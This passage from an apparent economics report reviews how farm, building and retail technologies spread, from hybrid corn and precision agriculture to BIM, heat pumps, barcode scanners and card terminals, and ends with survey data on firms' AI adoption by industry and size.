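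Rural sociologists objected to Griliches's emphasis on profit. In 1959 Lowell Brandner and Murray Straus reported that hybrid sorghum had spread faster in the parts of Kansas where farmers already knew hybrid corn than in the parts where sorghum mattered most to their income. Familiarity seemed to count for more than profit. Griliches replied in 1960 that familiarity versus profit was a false dichotomy. His model left room for knowledge, because he argued that farmers notice a large gain sooner than a small one.

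Griliches's own evidence gives another reason why the two sides were hard to separate. In the Corn Belt, salesmen who visited each farmer sold almost 90 per cent of the seed. In the South, farmers bought nearly all of theirs in shops, because farms grew too little corn to pay for a salesman's visit. Salesmen, from whom half the Iowa farmers had first heard of the seed, therefore went where selling it was profitable. Griliches had no figures on advertising or the work of extension agents, so his measure of acreage per farm probably reflects some of the effect of salesmen as well as the farmer's own gain.

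Griliches's account of supply has held up well, as has his finding that places with more to gain adopted faster. The sociologists were also right that people differ in ways that profit does not capture. Jonathan Skinner and Douglas Staiger later found that the states that took up hybrid corn early also tended to be early with tractors, computers and beta blockers, a type of heart drug. Schooling and the strength of community ties predicted early adoption better than income did. Profit alone is unlikely to explain this pattern, because the same states probably did not have the most to gain from four such different things.

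### Learning from one's own plot and the neighbour's

Foster and Rosenzweig (1995) measured what farmers learned by growing a crop, which neither side of the debate had done. They used a survey that followed rural Indian households from 1968 to 1971, when high-yielding wheat and rice were new. Following the same households let them control for lasting differences between farmers, such as the quality of their land. A household's profit from the new seed rose with its own experience and with its neighbours' experience, as the learning model predicts if farmers need to learn how to manage the crop. Farmers did not fully consider how much their trials would benefit the rest of the village, so they experimented less than would have been best for everyone.

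Neighbours can also act alike without learning from each other. Timothy Conley and Christopher Udry (2010) addressed this problem in southern Ghana, where farmers were starting to grow pineapples for export and did not know how much fertiliser to use. They asked each farmer whom he or she talked to about farming, rather than assuming that advice came from the nearest farm. When a contact got an unexpectedly good harvest, farmers moved their own fertiliser use towards that contact's level, and newcomers to pineapples reacted most. When Conley and Udry ran the same test on maize and cassava, which local people had grown for generations, they found no such effect.

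That last comparison is the strongest evidence in the study, because shared weather or a habit of imitation should have produced the same pattern in the old crops. It also suggests that advice matters mainly while a technology is new to the people using it.

### Kenyan maize and the farmers who switched back

Tavneet Suri (2011) took up the opposite possibility, that non-users have good reasons. Hybrid maize had been on sale in Kenya for decades and raised average yields a great deal, yet many households did not plant it. Using surveys of about 1,200 households between 1997 and 2004, she described the extra yield that farmer *i* would get from hybrid seed as

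gainᵢ = β + φ × θᵢ

Here β is the average gain and θᵢ is a fixed characteristic of the farmer and the land, which also affects ordinary yields. φ measures how strongly the gain depends on θᵢ. Nobody can observe θᵢ directly, but farmers choose seed partly by the gain they expect, so their planting history gives evidence about θᵢ. Households that always planted hybrid seed, never did, or switched between surveys should have different average values of θᵢ. By comparing these groups' yields with and without hybrid seed, Suri could estimate φ and then the gain for each group.

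Kenyan households that regularly planted hybrid seed made a moderate gain, while those that switched in and out gained roughly nothing. A small group that never planted it would have had the largest yield gain, but these households lived far from sellers of seed and fertiliser, and the cost of getting supplies could cancel the gain. The non-users therefore had a low return after costs in common, though not all of them had poor land for hybrids.

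The households that switched to or from hybrid seed give the best evidence on whether low returns or lack of knowledge limited its use. About 30 per cent of the sample switched between one survey and the next. Those that gave up hybrid seed had already grown it and seen the results, so a demonstration would have taught them little. If lack of knowledge had been the main obstacle, use should also have risen as farmers learned, but overall use stayed fairly steady.

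Suri's case is weaker for the households that never planted hybrid seed during the surveys. Their gain is extrapolated on the assumption that gains are linear in θᵢ. A household far from the seed shop is also far from the person who could explain the seed, so distance could reflect a lack of knowledge as well as the cost of getting seed.

### Steering and soil maps

Precision farming uses satellite positioning and sensors to manage a field in detail. Some of its tools need little knowledge, while others need a lot. Automatic steering, which needs little, keeps a tractor on its line, and the driver can see immediately whether the rows are straight. Farmers used it on 5.3 per cent of US corn acreage in 2001 and 58 per cent in 2016, according to the USDA Economic Research Service.

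Variable-rate fertiliser requires a series of judgements. Someone takes soil samples across the field, most often one for every 2.5 acres, and a laboratory measures the nutrients. An agronomist or a program then turns the results into a map for the spreader to follow, and the farmer learns only at harvest whether it worked. Yield maps also require judgement, because the machine can record a poor patch but someone has to work out whether the cause is drainage, disease or a lack of potash.

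In their survey of dealers, Erickson and Lowenberg-DeBoer also distinguish steering and automatic sprayer shut-offs, which need little information beyond the machine's position, from variable-rate work, which depends on information from many sources. The dealers' estimates of the share of local cropland using each tool fit that distinction fairly well.

| Technology | 2017 | 2021 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
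| Automatic steering | 60% | 76% | 74% |
| Planter that adjusts its own pressure on the soil | 14% | 40% | 39% |
| Variable-rate fertiliser | 38% | 51% | 43% |
| Variable-rate seeding | 13% | 23% | 20% |
| Different corn hybrids in different parts of a field | 7% | 15% | 9% |
| Maps of the soil's electrical conductivity | 9% | 17% | 9% |

A different group of dealers makes these estimates each year, so a change of a few points means little. Overall, use of the tools with built-in skill has fallen little, while use of some of those that need interpretation has fallen considerably. CropLife's report on the 2026 survey describes steering as steady and soil testing as slowly declining to half of the acreage.

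A lack of knowledge could explain low use of variable-rate fertiliser, but it explains the fall in use less well. Farmers and dealers have had the method since the 1990s and knew more about it in 2025 than in 2021. The fall looks more like what happened with the Kenyan households that tried hybrid maize and then stopped growing it. Fiechter (2026), in *Extracting Value from Precision Agriculture Technology is Difficult*, notes that farmers often struggle to work out the financial return from such tools. In South Dakota, farmers who had not adopted them had no idea how their profits would change.

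Part of the difficulty may be that nobody knows the right answer. Erickson and Lowenberg-DeBoer write that some fertiliser recommendations are decades old and that agronomists are nowhere near making full use of yield maps. A farmer could read a conductivity map perfectly and still not know how to act on it, because researchers have found it hard to link the readings to a better dose. Training farmers would not remove this limit on capability.

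Automatic steering also shows that ease of use does little to spread a technology among small farms. In 2023, 70 per cent of large crop farms used it, against 52 per cent of midsize farms and 9 per cent of small family farms, according to the USDA Economic Research Service's *America's Farms and Ranches at a Glance, 2024 Edition* (2024). For variable-rate tools the shares were 45, 32 and 5 per cent. Jonathan McFadden, one of the economists who produced the figures, said that larger farms benefit more, though he added that a divide in technical confidence might play some part. Most likely, small farms have too few acres to cover the cost. Of the farms that used automatic steering, 64 per cent said they did so partly to reduce operator fatigue and half said they did so to save labour. Both benefits matter more to someone who drives a tractor for weeks on end.

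The newest federal figures look much lower because they count every farm equally. USDA National Agricultural Statistics Service's *Technology Use (Farm Computer Usage and Ownership)* (2025) reports that 22 per cent of farms used at least one precision practice in 2025, down from 27 per cent in 2023. The question covered practices from satellite steering to electronic ear tags and robotic milking. Use also fell in leading states, from 54 to 42 per cent in Iowa and from 55 to 41 per cent in Nebraska. Wongpiyabovorn, Wang and Oyebanji (2026), in *Trends and Drivers of Precision Agriculture Adoption*, found a rate of only 12.2 per cent in the 2022 farm census. Use can hardly have more than doubled in one year, so the surveys' methods must account for much of the gap between the 2022 and 2023 figures, and perhaps for some of the later fall.

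### What dealers say holds them back

Dealers blame farmers' reluctance to use precision services on money more often than on a lack of knowledge or trust. In 2025, 55 per cent agreed that pressure on farm incomes limited the use of these services, and 36 per cent that the services cost many customers more than they gained. About a third said that customers lacked confidence in the recommendations, and 31 per cent that interpreting the information took too much of customers' time. The share citing income pressure follows the farm economy. It was only 25 per cent in 2013, when farm incomes were at a record high, and 78 per cent in 2019.

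Dealers' most common problem in their own businesses was finding employees who could deliver precision services. Just over half said this was hard, while 45 per cent cited the cost of equipment and 41 per cent cited low fees. About a third said the equipment was too complex for many of their staff. This is the best evidence in the survey that suppliers' knowledge limits what reaches the farm. But the share reporting trouble finding staff was 47 per cent in 2004 and has stayed between 44 and 63 per cent since, both when precision farming grew quickly and when it shrank. The shortage has changed too little to explain much of the rise and fall in use, although it may keep use lower than it would otherwise be.

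Dealers have also become less sure that the work pays. CropLife (2026) reports that, averaged across services, 54 per cent were at least breaking even in 2026, down from 66 per cent in 2024, while the share who did not know whether a service was profitable rose from 13 to 35 per cent. Dealers were still least certain about the newest services. Most also worried that AI would miss local conditions, and said that their staff would need training to use it well. The first worry deserves to be taken seriously, because dealers have spent thirty years selling recommendations that were supposed to fit each part of a field.

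### What historical records cannot show

None of these studies had a randomly assigned control group. Suri's study and Conley and Udry's used careful comparisons instead, but still relied on assumptions about why farmers differed. Randomised trials with farmers and seed dealers require fewer such assumptions.

The official data on hybrid corn also have a flaw that affects the S-shaped curve. Government statisticians adjusted farmers' replies to a postal survey that about 70 per cent of recipients ignored, and they were instructed to use a growth curve when in doubt. Griliches read the correspondence and concluded that the replies had influenced the figures much more than the smoothing had. Even so, some of the curve's excellent fit may reflect the smoothing rather than how farmers actually adopted the corn.

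A more serious problem is that historians and economists prefer to study technologies that succeeded. In Kansas, the extra money spent on hybrid seed returned between 300 and 1,000 per cent, and Griliches warned that his numerical results would not carry over to other inventions. With a return that large, almost any delay looks like a failure of information, because nearly everyone eventually adopts. A program that saves a grower two hours of paperwork a month might spread slowly for the same reason as hybrid corn, or might never be worth the trouble, and the history of hybrid corn is not enough to tell which.

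The dealer survey also follows products that never caught on. Sensors that judge a crop's need for nitrogen from the greenness of its leaves have been on sale for many years, but in 2025 dealers estimated that farmers used them on 5 per cent of the land. Erickson and Lowenberg-DeBoer give a practical explanation. By the time the leaves show a shortage, the crop may already have lost yield, and many farmers are unwilling to rely on a late application that wet ground could delay.

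## How earlier technologies spread in building and in small shops

House-builders, like farmers, hear about most new products from the people who sell them. No government has tracked building methods for a century the way the United States has tracked corn, so the evidence comes mainly from a few surveys. These asked American builders whom they listen to, what puts them off new products and which products they use.

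### What makes a house-builder try something new

In *Task and Environmental Uncertainty and Adoption of Technological Innovations by Home Builders* (1994), Toole studied how builders who use a product early differ from those who wait. He telephoned 191 firms in seven regions, of which 106 agreed to take part. He analysed 100 of these, which built an average of 21 homes a year. He later published a journal article on the subject, *Uncertainty and Home Builders' Adoption of Technological Innovations* (1998).

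Toole read each builder a list of twelve products and methods that had not yet spread widely, and counted how many the firm used regularly. He classed six, including steel studs, plastic water pipes and computer-aided design, as highly uncertain, meaning that a builder could not easily find out beforehand whether the product would last, what it would really cost, or how buyers, subcontractors and inspectors would react. The other six, such as house wrap and software for estimating or scheduling, were less uncertain. One builder told him, "We don't like to be guinea pigs." Another said that people who drive past and see vinyl siding going up assume the house is cheap.

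Builders who drew on more sources of information used more of both kinds of product. Toole asked about nine sources, and each additional source was associated with using about a quarter of a product more, so a builder with four more sources than another would use about one more of the six products. The number of homes a firm built, its age and the price of its houses made no reliable difference.

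Firms also used 0.7 more of the uncertain products, other things equal, if someone involved in the choice had worked in the building trades. An architect or engineer helped only with the less uncertain ones. Toole's explanation is that people from the trades can foresee how a product will fit with the rest of the job. This takes tacit knowledge of building rather than knowledge of the product, and a salesman can't easily supply it.

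Toole concluded that most builders were neither apathetic nor excessively conservative. His interviews do not prove that information causes adoption, because a builder who likes new products will probably ask more people about them. Location also mattered. Builders in New York used 1.1 fewer of the uncertain products than similar builders in Colorado, a difference as large as four sources of information would explain.

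### Everybody listens to the salesman

Koebel, Papadakis and colleagues (2004), in *The Diffusion of Innovation in the Residential Building Industry*, surveyed 247 builders for the US Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD). About three quarters had ten or fewer employees. On a five-point scale of influence, 60 per cent gave one of the top two ratings to sales and supplier representatives, 54 per cent to subcontractors and 8 per cent to universities. For adopting something new, 84 per cent gave suppliers' cooperation one of the top two ratings.

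The survey also gave each firm an innovation score, with more points for rarer products, and these scores make sellers look less decisive than the answers do. Builders who relied heavily on representatives, subcontractors and other builders scored no higher than the rest. High scorers paid more attention to universities, government technology programmes and homebuyers. Toole similarly found that relying on local suppliers did not distinguish early users from late ones, although relying on subcontractors did. A source that reaches every builder cannot explain why some act sooner, even if few would act without it.

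In the survey, about 42 per cent of builders agreed that subcontractors do not usually want to adapt to new products, and 32 per cent that their own workers find new methods hard to learn. Yet the firms that agreed most strongly had slightly higher innovation scores, presumably because they had tried more new things and met more resistance. More than three quarters of the builders bought new products only from established companies that stand behind them, which is a reasonable precaution when they remember products that failed.

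Survey findings on firm size differ. Blackley and Shepard (1996), in *The Diffusion of Innovation in Home Building*, used 1987 data on 417 builders and found that size was one of the main influences on how many of ten innovations a firm used. They found no evidence that the fragmentation of the industry reduced adoption. Koebel's team, like Toole, found no link between adoption and staff numbers or output, but firms that belonged to regional or national companies scored higher.

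Differences between the samples probably explain much of the disagreement. Toole left out the four largest firms he interviewed, and only five of the firms in the HUD survey had 100 or more employees. Koebel and Cavell (2006), in *Characteristics of Innovative Production Home Builders*, surveyed builders of at least 200 homes a year and found that the larger national companies were more innovative than the smaller ones. At head offices, 93 per cent of respondents said that the corporate head of purchasing, a job that doesn't exist in a three-person firm, had significant influence over new products.

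The effect of a builder's size also varies by product, according to the trade body's annual survey. The average builder in the 2001 survey completed 16 detached houses a year.

| Product | Share of new detached houses, 1995 | Share, 2001 | Houses a year completed by the average builder using it, 2001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oriented strand board under floors | 43% | 59% | 19 |
| Vinyl windows | 21% | 44% | 19 |
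| Fibre cement siding | 2% | 11% | 17 |
| Wall frames that arrive as panels | 5% | 9% | 50 |
| Light steel outside walls | 0.3% | 0.7% | 15 |
| Structural insulated panels | 0.13% | 0.15% | 9 |

Oriented strand board is cheaper than the plywood it replaces, and a crew can lay it in much the same way. A structural insulated panel combines wall frame and insulation in one piece, so electricians and other trades have to work differently too. Koebel and colleagues suggest that small builders may be more flexible about such changes, while large ones wait until the benefits are clear. Hardly anyone followed the small builders in using the panels. As with automatic steering and variable-rate fertiliser, the product that required little of its users spread, while the one that required a lot did not. But the houses with insulated panels also cost 21 per cent more per square foot than the average,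 so skill was not the only obstacle.

### Shared models of buildings

Building information modelling (BIM) replaces flat drawings with a shared three-dimensional model in which each wall, pipe and beam carries data such as its size, material and cost. An engineer can see that a duct runs through a beam before anyone builds either. BIM is the industry's closest precedent for AI because it is software, takes weeks or months to learn, and changes office work while leaving most work on site as it was.

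In North America, the share of firms using building information modelling (BIM) rose from 17 per cent in 2007 to 71 per cent in 2012 among those surveyed by the publisher McGraw-Hill Construction. By 2012 about nine in ten large firms used it, but only about half of small ones. The gap remained in the American Institute of Architects' survey for 2019, in which practically every practice with 50 or more staff used BIM on paid work, while well under half of those with fewer than ten did.

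Lack of awareness of BIM cannot explain much of that gap. In Britain, NBS, a company that supplies building specifications, ran a yearly survey of designers and other building professionals. In the first survey, around 2010, about 40 per cent had never heard of BIM and 13 per cent used it. Two years later only about 5 per cent had not heard of it, but fewer than 40 per cent used it. Use reached about 70 per cent by 2020, some eight years after nearly everyone in the survey had heard of BIM.

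The British government announced in 2011 that it would require BIM on centrally funded projects from 2016, which surely made more people aware of it. The rule's effect on use is less clear, since American firms took up BIM without a national requirement. Most respondents to these surveys were designers with an interest in BIM, so the figures are weak evidence about plasterers or roofers.

Small firms have good reasons to hold back from BIM. Licences and training cost about as much per person for a firm that does three small jobs a year as for one that designs hospitals, and a kitchen extension has few ducts that could collide with beams. A BIM model is also less useful if the electrician and the client still work from paper. Dubois and Gadde observed that building teams break up after each job, so a small firm that has persuaded one set of partners to use BIM must start again with the next.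 AI may spread more easily in such firms, because a program that counts doors on an ordinary drawing does not require anyone else on the project to change how they work.

### Heat pumps and the people who fit them

A heat pump uses electricity to move heat into a house from the air or the ground outside. How well it works depends heavily on the installer, who has to calculate how much heat the house loses, choose the right size of pump and radiators, and set the system to run at the lowest temperature that keeps the house warm. If the installer gets this wrong, the owner pays more for electricity and may blame the heat pump.

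The products in the HUD survey included heat pumps that also heat household water. Of the builders who answered, 17 per cent were using them, 15 per cent had tried them and stopped, and 68 per cent had never tried them. Nearly half of those who had tried the pumps had stopped using them, compared with about one in nine of those who had tried floors on engineered wooden joists. Koebel and colleagues had expected far fewer users, and suspected that some builders did not know how this kind of heat pump differed from others. Nobody asked builders why they had stopped using the pumps, and poor installation is only one possible reason.

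Better evidence on skill comes from a 2010 report by Britain's Energy Saving Trust, which monitored heat pumps in 83 homes. Results varied widely, and many systems performed well below what their makers had led people to expect. The trust's engineers traced much of the shortfall to design, installation and controls. They later modified some of the systems, and many of those became more efficient. So the same heat pump delivers less when its fitters lack skill, which lowers the saving in the threshold model whether or not the customer knows why.

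It is less clear that training installers raises sales. Sweden subsidised heat pumps in the early 1980s, and inexperienced firms rushed in to fit them. Poor installations damaged the product's reputation, and sales collapsed when the subsidy ended and oil became cheap. According to Bernadett Kiss, Lena Neij and Martin Jakob, the market recovered in the 1990s after the authorities ran a competition for better models and supported testing, information and installer training. Because these changes happened together, nobody can say how much the training contributed.

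Some American utilities have moved their rebates for efficient equipment from the customer to the wholesaler, which gives the wholesaler a reason to keep the equipment in stock. Having it in stock matters when a heater fails in January and the household will take whatever the installer can get the same day. Utilities that made this change, beginning with Pacific Gas and Electric in California in 1998, have reported several times as many units claiming the rebate. But some of those buyers would have bought the equipment anyway, and the payment lowers the price as well as motivating the seller.

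Hunt Allcott and Richard Sweeney's *The Role of Sales Agents in Information Disclosure* (2017) reports a field experiment with a large American retailer that sold efficient gas water heaters. They varied the information that sales staff were to give, the customer's rebate and the staff's bonus for a sale. Neither the information nor the bonus had a detectable effect by itself, but a large rebate combined with a bonus substantially raised the efficient heaters' share of sales. Staff gave the information mainly to customers who already seemed interested, so telling sellers about a product did not ensure that buyers heard about it.

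The spread of heat pumps across the United States also fits an explanation based on cost. In *The Economic Determinants of Heat Pump Adoption*, the economist Lucas Davis found that ownership closely follows climate and electricity prices and has almost no relation to household income. Heat pumps are common in the mild South-East, where electricity is cheap. Installers there know the equipment well, but they probably learned it because customers wanted it, just as corn salesmen went to the places that grew corn.

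### Small sites and falling productivity

Many economists would start instead with how the whole industry is organised. Goolsbee and Syverson (2022), in *The Strange and Awful Path of Productivity in the U.S. Construction Sector*, calculated that value added per construction worker (the value of output minus purchased materials and services) was about 40 per cent lower in 2020 than in 1970. Construction productivity had grown faster than that of the economy as a whole during the 1950s and well into the 1960s.

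Neither low investment nor a faulty price index, the obvious explanations, accounts well for the measured fall in construction productivity. The industry's capital has grown 7.8-fold since 1950, against 6.5-fold for the whole economy. Goolsbee and Syverson showed that the fall disappears if one adjusts construction output by the general price level. But material prices and wages in construction rose about as fast as elsewhere, and the number of houses built per worker, which needs no price index, has also stagnated or fallen. Garcia and Molloy (2023), in *Reexamining Lackluster Productivity Growth in Construction*, made generous allowance for improvements in houses that the statistics miss, and still found weak growth.

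The national accounts show no intellectual property in construction before 1970. This category covers research and purchased software. Builders then accumulated it faster than the rest of the economy did, but per employee they still have only about a tenth as much as the economy as a whole. Their productivity went on falling behind, so more software has not been enough to reverse the trend.

In *Why Has Construction Productivity Stagnated?*, D'Amico, Glaeser and colleagues (2023) blame local land-use rules for the stagnation. Homes built per construction worker stayed flat from 1900 to the mid-1930s, rose steeply until about 1970 and then plunged, so they argue that nothing inherent in homebuilding prevents productivity growth. In the 1960s the biggest builders put up thousands of homes on single tracts of more than 5,000 acres. In a sample of land bought for detached houses between 2013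 and 2018, the median parcel was seven acres.

Their model explains how a planning rule can affect technology:

1. The larger a project, the less likely the local authority is to approve it, so builders propose smaller ones.
2. An owner can supervise two sites of a hundred houses more easily than a hundred sites of two, so small projects keep firms small.
3. A small firm spreads the cost of a new method over few houses, and so invests less in new methods.

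The data fit the model reasonably well. Two fifths of the people who build new detached houses work in firms with fewer than five employees, compared with 2 per cent in manufacturing. In American places with rules as strict as San Francisco's, firms that construct buildings tend to have 12 per cent lower receipts per establishment than in places with rules as strict as Atlanta's, and the share of their workers employed by large firms tends to be a third lower. Patents per employee in construction and manufacturing moved together through the 1950s, but after 1970 they rose sharply in manufacturing and fell in construction.

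D'Amico and colleagues also found that house-building firms with at least 500 employees produce four times as many homes per employee as firms with fewer than 20. Assuming that half of the link between size and output is causal, they estimate that residential builders would be about 60 per cent more productive with manufacturing's mix of firm sizes. But subcontracting may inflate the link. According to Emrath's figures, large builders' own staff do only 8 per cent of the work, compared with 18 per cent at the smallest builders. With those shares, a large builder would produce more than twice as many homes per employee as one of the smallest even if everyone on site worked at the same speed. The writer Brian Potter thinks that house-building has almost no economies of scale, an argument that Managerial Econ's *(Lack of) Economies of Scale in Home Building* (2026) summarises.

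Workers assemble factory-built homes indoors, and a single federal code has covered these homes since 1976. Yet *Productivity in Manufactured Housing* (2026) shows that the factories' total factor productivity fell by more than 40 per cent between 1999 and 2015, a decline that rules about building sites can't easily explain. Demand had collapsed when lenders stopped financing the poorest buyers, and output fell from about 375,000 homes a year to fewer than 80,000. Moving a finished home costs $13 to $14 a mile, so a factory in Alabama can't take over the customers of one that closes in Oregon.

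The same essay also makes the best argument in this literature for a knowledge gap. Most of these factories still use hand tools, and many track homes along the line on paper. Managers stay for decades, few people arrive from other kinds of manufacturing, and the plants are mostly in rural areas. Better methods would not require advanced technology, so people in the industry seem not to know what is routine elsewhere. The essay gives this as a likely cause but does not measure it. Weak demand may also explain the old methods, because a factory that has lost most of its orders has little reason to reorganise its line.

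Structure and skill may also reinforce each other. Nour (2026), in *Fragmentation and Turnover Hold Back Labor Productivity*, compared American builders of detached houses, whose output per hour has been flat since 1987, with builders of apartments, whose output per hour has risen. He simulated both industries, fitting the model separately to each one's records. In the version that fitted best, detached house-building depended more on what individual workers knew, and lost more of that knowledge because workers left sooner. The model has twenty adjustable numbers, so it could fit the past for the wrong reasons. The comparison still counts against the land-use explanation, because apartment builders need planning permission too.

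On balance, the land-use account better explains why builders have little to gain from investing in new methods than which builders use them. Goldman Sachs estimates reported in NAHB's *3 Major Factors Limiting American Construction Productivity* (2026) are consistent with this. By these estimates, technology has added 0.8 percentage points a year to construction productivity since 1965, against 1 to 1.3 points in other industries, and regulation has taken away 0.7. The technology shortfall is therefore 0.2 to 0.5 points, smaller than the loss from regulation, and builders' ignorance could explain only part of that shortfall.

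### Barcodes at the checkout

A cashier in an Ohio supermarket scanned the first barcode on a grocery item in June 1974. Scanning was easy to learn, yet most shops waited years to buy the equipment, so shopkeepers' lack of skill was evidently not the main obstacle.

Store size was one of the main influences on when American grocery chains installed barcode scanners. In *A Dynamic Analysis of the Adoption of a New Technology* (1987), the economists Sharon Levin, Stanford Levin and John Meisel found that chains with larger stores installed them earlier. In *Raising the Barcode Scanner* (2012), Emek Basker matched records of scanner installations with census data on the same stores and estimated that a scanner raised sales per unit of labour by about 4.5 per cent on average in the first few years.

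That figure favours large stores. A hypothetical supermarket with 80 full-time workers could serve the same customers with three or four fewer. A corner shop with three full-time workers would save about five hours a week, spread across people it needs behind the counter anyway. Both would have had to buy scanners and a computer to run them. Basker found that early gains were small relative to the fixed cost even in stores that installed scanners, and concluded that their owners were counting on later benefits.

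Those benefits depended on other firms. A scanner is useless for a tin without a code, and manufacturers had little reason to redesign labels until enough shops could read them. Basker found larger gains in stores that sold more packaged goods, which were the most likely to carry codes. She and Timothy Simcoe later studied manufacturers in *Upstream, Downstream* (2021) and found the same dependence, with adoption by some firms encouraging adoption by others. Several states also removed one of the main savings by requiring shops to keep putting a price on every item.

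A course for grocers in 1976 would not have changed any of this. Knowledge mattered more later, when a shop could use its sales records to decide what to stock and when to reorder, which took more skill than scanning a packet.

### Card terminals in Mexico

Shops in Mexico provide a cleaner test, because the government gave customers debit cards and left shopkeepers to decide for themselves how to respond. Between 2009 and 2012 it gave about a million cards to poor households that received its cash benefits. It did this town by town, so Sean Higgins's *Financial Technology Adoption* (2024) could compare towns that got the cards early with towns that got them later.

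Small shops responded by installing card terminals. The number of corner stores with a terminal rose by about 3 per cent in the first two months and was about 18 per cent higher after two years. Card ownership among other people in the area then rose by 21 per cent. Richer customers moved about 13 per cent of their supermarket spending to small shops, whose sales and profits went up.

The programme did not train shopkeepers. They adopted card terminals, which they already knew about, once more of their customers could use them. Their shops were small, but size matters less for a card terminal than for a 1970s scanner because a terminal does not require a large outlay.

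Because the rise was gradual, learning may have played some part. Some owners may have installed a terminal only after seeing one in a neighbour's shop, and others may have waited until enough customers asked. The 18 per cent increase was also from a small base, so many corner stores still took only cash. Fees or a wish to hide sales from the tax office could explain this as well as ignorance could. Evidence on how to remedy any lack of know-how among these owners has to come from trials that taught shopkeepers directly.

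Barcodes and card terminals are an imperfect guide to AI because their usefulness to a shop depended on its suppliers and customers, while a chatbot works for the first shop that uses it. If that dependence were all that had slowed small shops down, they should have taken up chatbots quickly. Slow uptake would suggest that the saving is small, that owners do not know what to ask for, or that the answers aren't good enough.

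### Dealers, scale and skill in the two industries

Suppliers bring most new technology to both building and small shops, but those serving shops do more to install and maintain it. A bank or till company delivers a card terminal, sets it up and repairs it, so the shopkeeper needs to know little more than how to use it. A builder's merchant delivers a heat pump, but a subcontractor whom the merchant does not employ has to get it working. Teaching the supplier may be enough for shops, but in building someone has to teach the subcontractor too, and 42 per cent of the builders in the HUD survey thought that subcontractors were usually unwilling to change.

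In both building and retail, adoption depends on scale. For scanners, what mattered was the size of the store, and for BIM or factory-made wall panels it is the number and size of projects. Small firms in both industries still took up products that required little money or learning to start using, such as vinyl windows and card terminals.

The industries differ most in how much skill the technologies required. Poor installation can spoil a good heat pump, and the builders in Toole's study chose uncertain products more readily when someone in the firm had worked in the trades. Shop staff needed no comparable skill to use scanners or card terminals. On this evidence, gaps in practitioners' knowledge are a more plausible obstacle in building than in shops, and in building they are more a lack of skill and judgement than a lack of awareness of the technology.

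## What firms report about using AI, and why they do not

In official surveys in the United States and Britain, builders report some of the lowest rates of AI use, and shops report below-average rates. The most common reason non-users give is that their firm has no use for it.

### Use by industry in the official surveys

The largest survey, the Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey, questions about 1.2 million American employers once every twelve weeks. The bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reports that between 17 and 20 per cent of firms used AI from December 2025 to May 2026. At the end of that period the rate was about 14 per cent in retail, 34 per cent in finance and insurance and 40 per cent in information. Garcia Luna's *AI adoption in business grows steadily but unevenly* (2026) reports that fewer than 10 per cent of construction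 firms used AI, based on answers the bureau collected over the winter.

These rates depend on how the question is worded. Until November 2025 the bureau asked only about AI used "in producing goods or services", and about 10 per cent of firms said yes. A builder who used a chatbot to write quotations could honestly have said no. The bureau then asked about AI in any business function, and the Economic Innovation Group, an American research organisation, puts the rate under the new wording at 17.3 per cent. Most of that jump came from the change in wording, so a chart that joins the two series greatly exaggerates how fast firms took up AI that autumn.

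The British statistics office, ONS, counts a firm as an AI user if it reports using at least one technology from a list that includes image processing and the large language models behind chatbots. On this measure, the share of firms with ten or more staff using AI rose from about 12 per cent in September 2023 to about 35 per cent in June 2026. In construction it was 13 per cent.

Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) commissioned a separate telephone survey of 3,500 firms in early 2025. DSIT's *AI Adoption Research* found that 88 per cent of construction firms and 86 per cent of retail and distribution firms neither used AI nor planned to, so at most 12 per cent of construction firms and 14 per cent of retail and distribution firms used it.

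| Survey | Firms asked | What counts as use | All firms | Construction | Information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Census Bureau, winter and spring 2026 | Employers of any size, except farms | AI in any business function in the last two weeks | 17–20% | Under 10% | 40% |
| ONS, June 2026 | Ten or more staff for the all-firms rate; no farms, banks or insurers | At least one technology on a list | 35% | 13% | 58% |
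| DSIT, February to May 2025 | Private firms with five or more staff | At least one AI technology, including pilots | 16% | At most 12% | 43% |

The British government repeated its survey a year later, interviewing 3,503 firms by telephone between January and April (Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade, *Artificial intelligence adoption research 2026*, 2026). The share of firms using AI had doubled to 32 per cent, according to Ingham's *Nearly half of real estate businesses now use AI, government survey finds* (2026). It had reached 61 per cent in information and communication, and 39 per cent in both finance and business services.

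Construction may have missed most of this growth. British figures for the industry were at most 12 per cent in early 2025 and 13 per cent in mid-2026. They come from different surveys, so they don't establish a trend, but if builders had kept pace with other firms, the 2026 figure should have been nearer to 20 per cent.

### Small firms and shallow use

The headline rates largely leave out people who work alone. The Census Bureau surveys only employers, which excludes most small American construction businesses. DSIT left out firms with fewer than five staff, and ONS excludes firms with fewer than ten from its headline rate because a few replies from them can change the total substantially.

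Between December 2025 and May 2026, AI use rose in American firms with at least 20 staff but did not change significantly in smaller ones. Garcia Luna reports that 17 per cent of firms with fewer than 20 employees use AI, compared with 30 per cent of those with at least 250. Use varies more by industry than by firm size, so a lack of staff explains at most part of why builders lag.

Most firms that use AI use it lightly. In the ONS survey, only 10 per cent of the firms using AI said they used it extensively, or 3.5 per cent of all firms with ten or more staff. The average user had 1.6 of the listed technologies in 2026, only slightly more than the 1.4 in 2023. In the DSIT survey, 89 per cent of the construction firms that used AI said that fewer than half of their staff did so. One small builder in the east of England told DSIT's interviewers that the firm used Copilot and ChatGPT "in a very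 basic manner once a month". A firm like that could count as a user in Britain but might well answer no to the American question about use in the last two weeks.

American firms that use AI use it mostly for office work. Bonney, Breaux and colleagues (2026), in *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, analysed answers to extra questions that the Census Bureau asked from November 2025 to February 2026. More than half of the firms using AI used it for sales and marketing, and 57 per cent used it in three or fewer functions. Firms used it least in production, distribution and sourcing, which take up most of the day in a building firm or a shop.

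American wholesalers take up AI more slowly than firms in general, and many small and midsize ones are still at an early stage, according to Distribution Strategy Group's *Census Bureau Data Show Wholesale Trade Lagging National AI Adoption Rate* (2026). Wholesalers include many of the builders' merchants and farm suppliers from whom small firms might hear about AI, and those that don't use it are unlikely to teach their customers about it.

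### Farms

The official AI surveys contain almost no data on farms. The Census Bureau's figure for agriculture, also under 10 per cent, excludes farms and covers only the rest of the sector, such as forestry, fishing and services to growers. ONS excludes agriculture altogether, and DSIT combined it with mining, manufacturing and energy.

In the MorganMyers survey, 75 per cent of farmers had used tools such as ChatGPT, and a little over a third used them at least weekly. The weekly share is the fair one to compare with the Census Bureau's question about use in the past two weeks. It is more than three times the rate in construction, though farmers keener on AI were probably more likely to reply.

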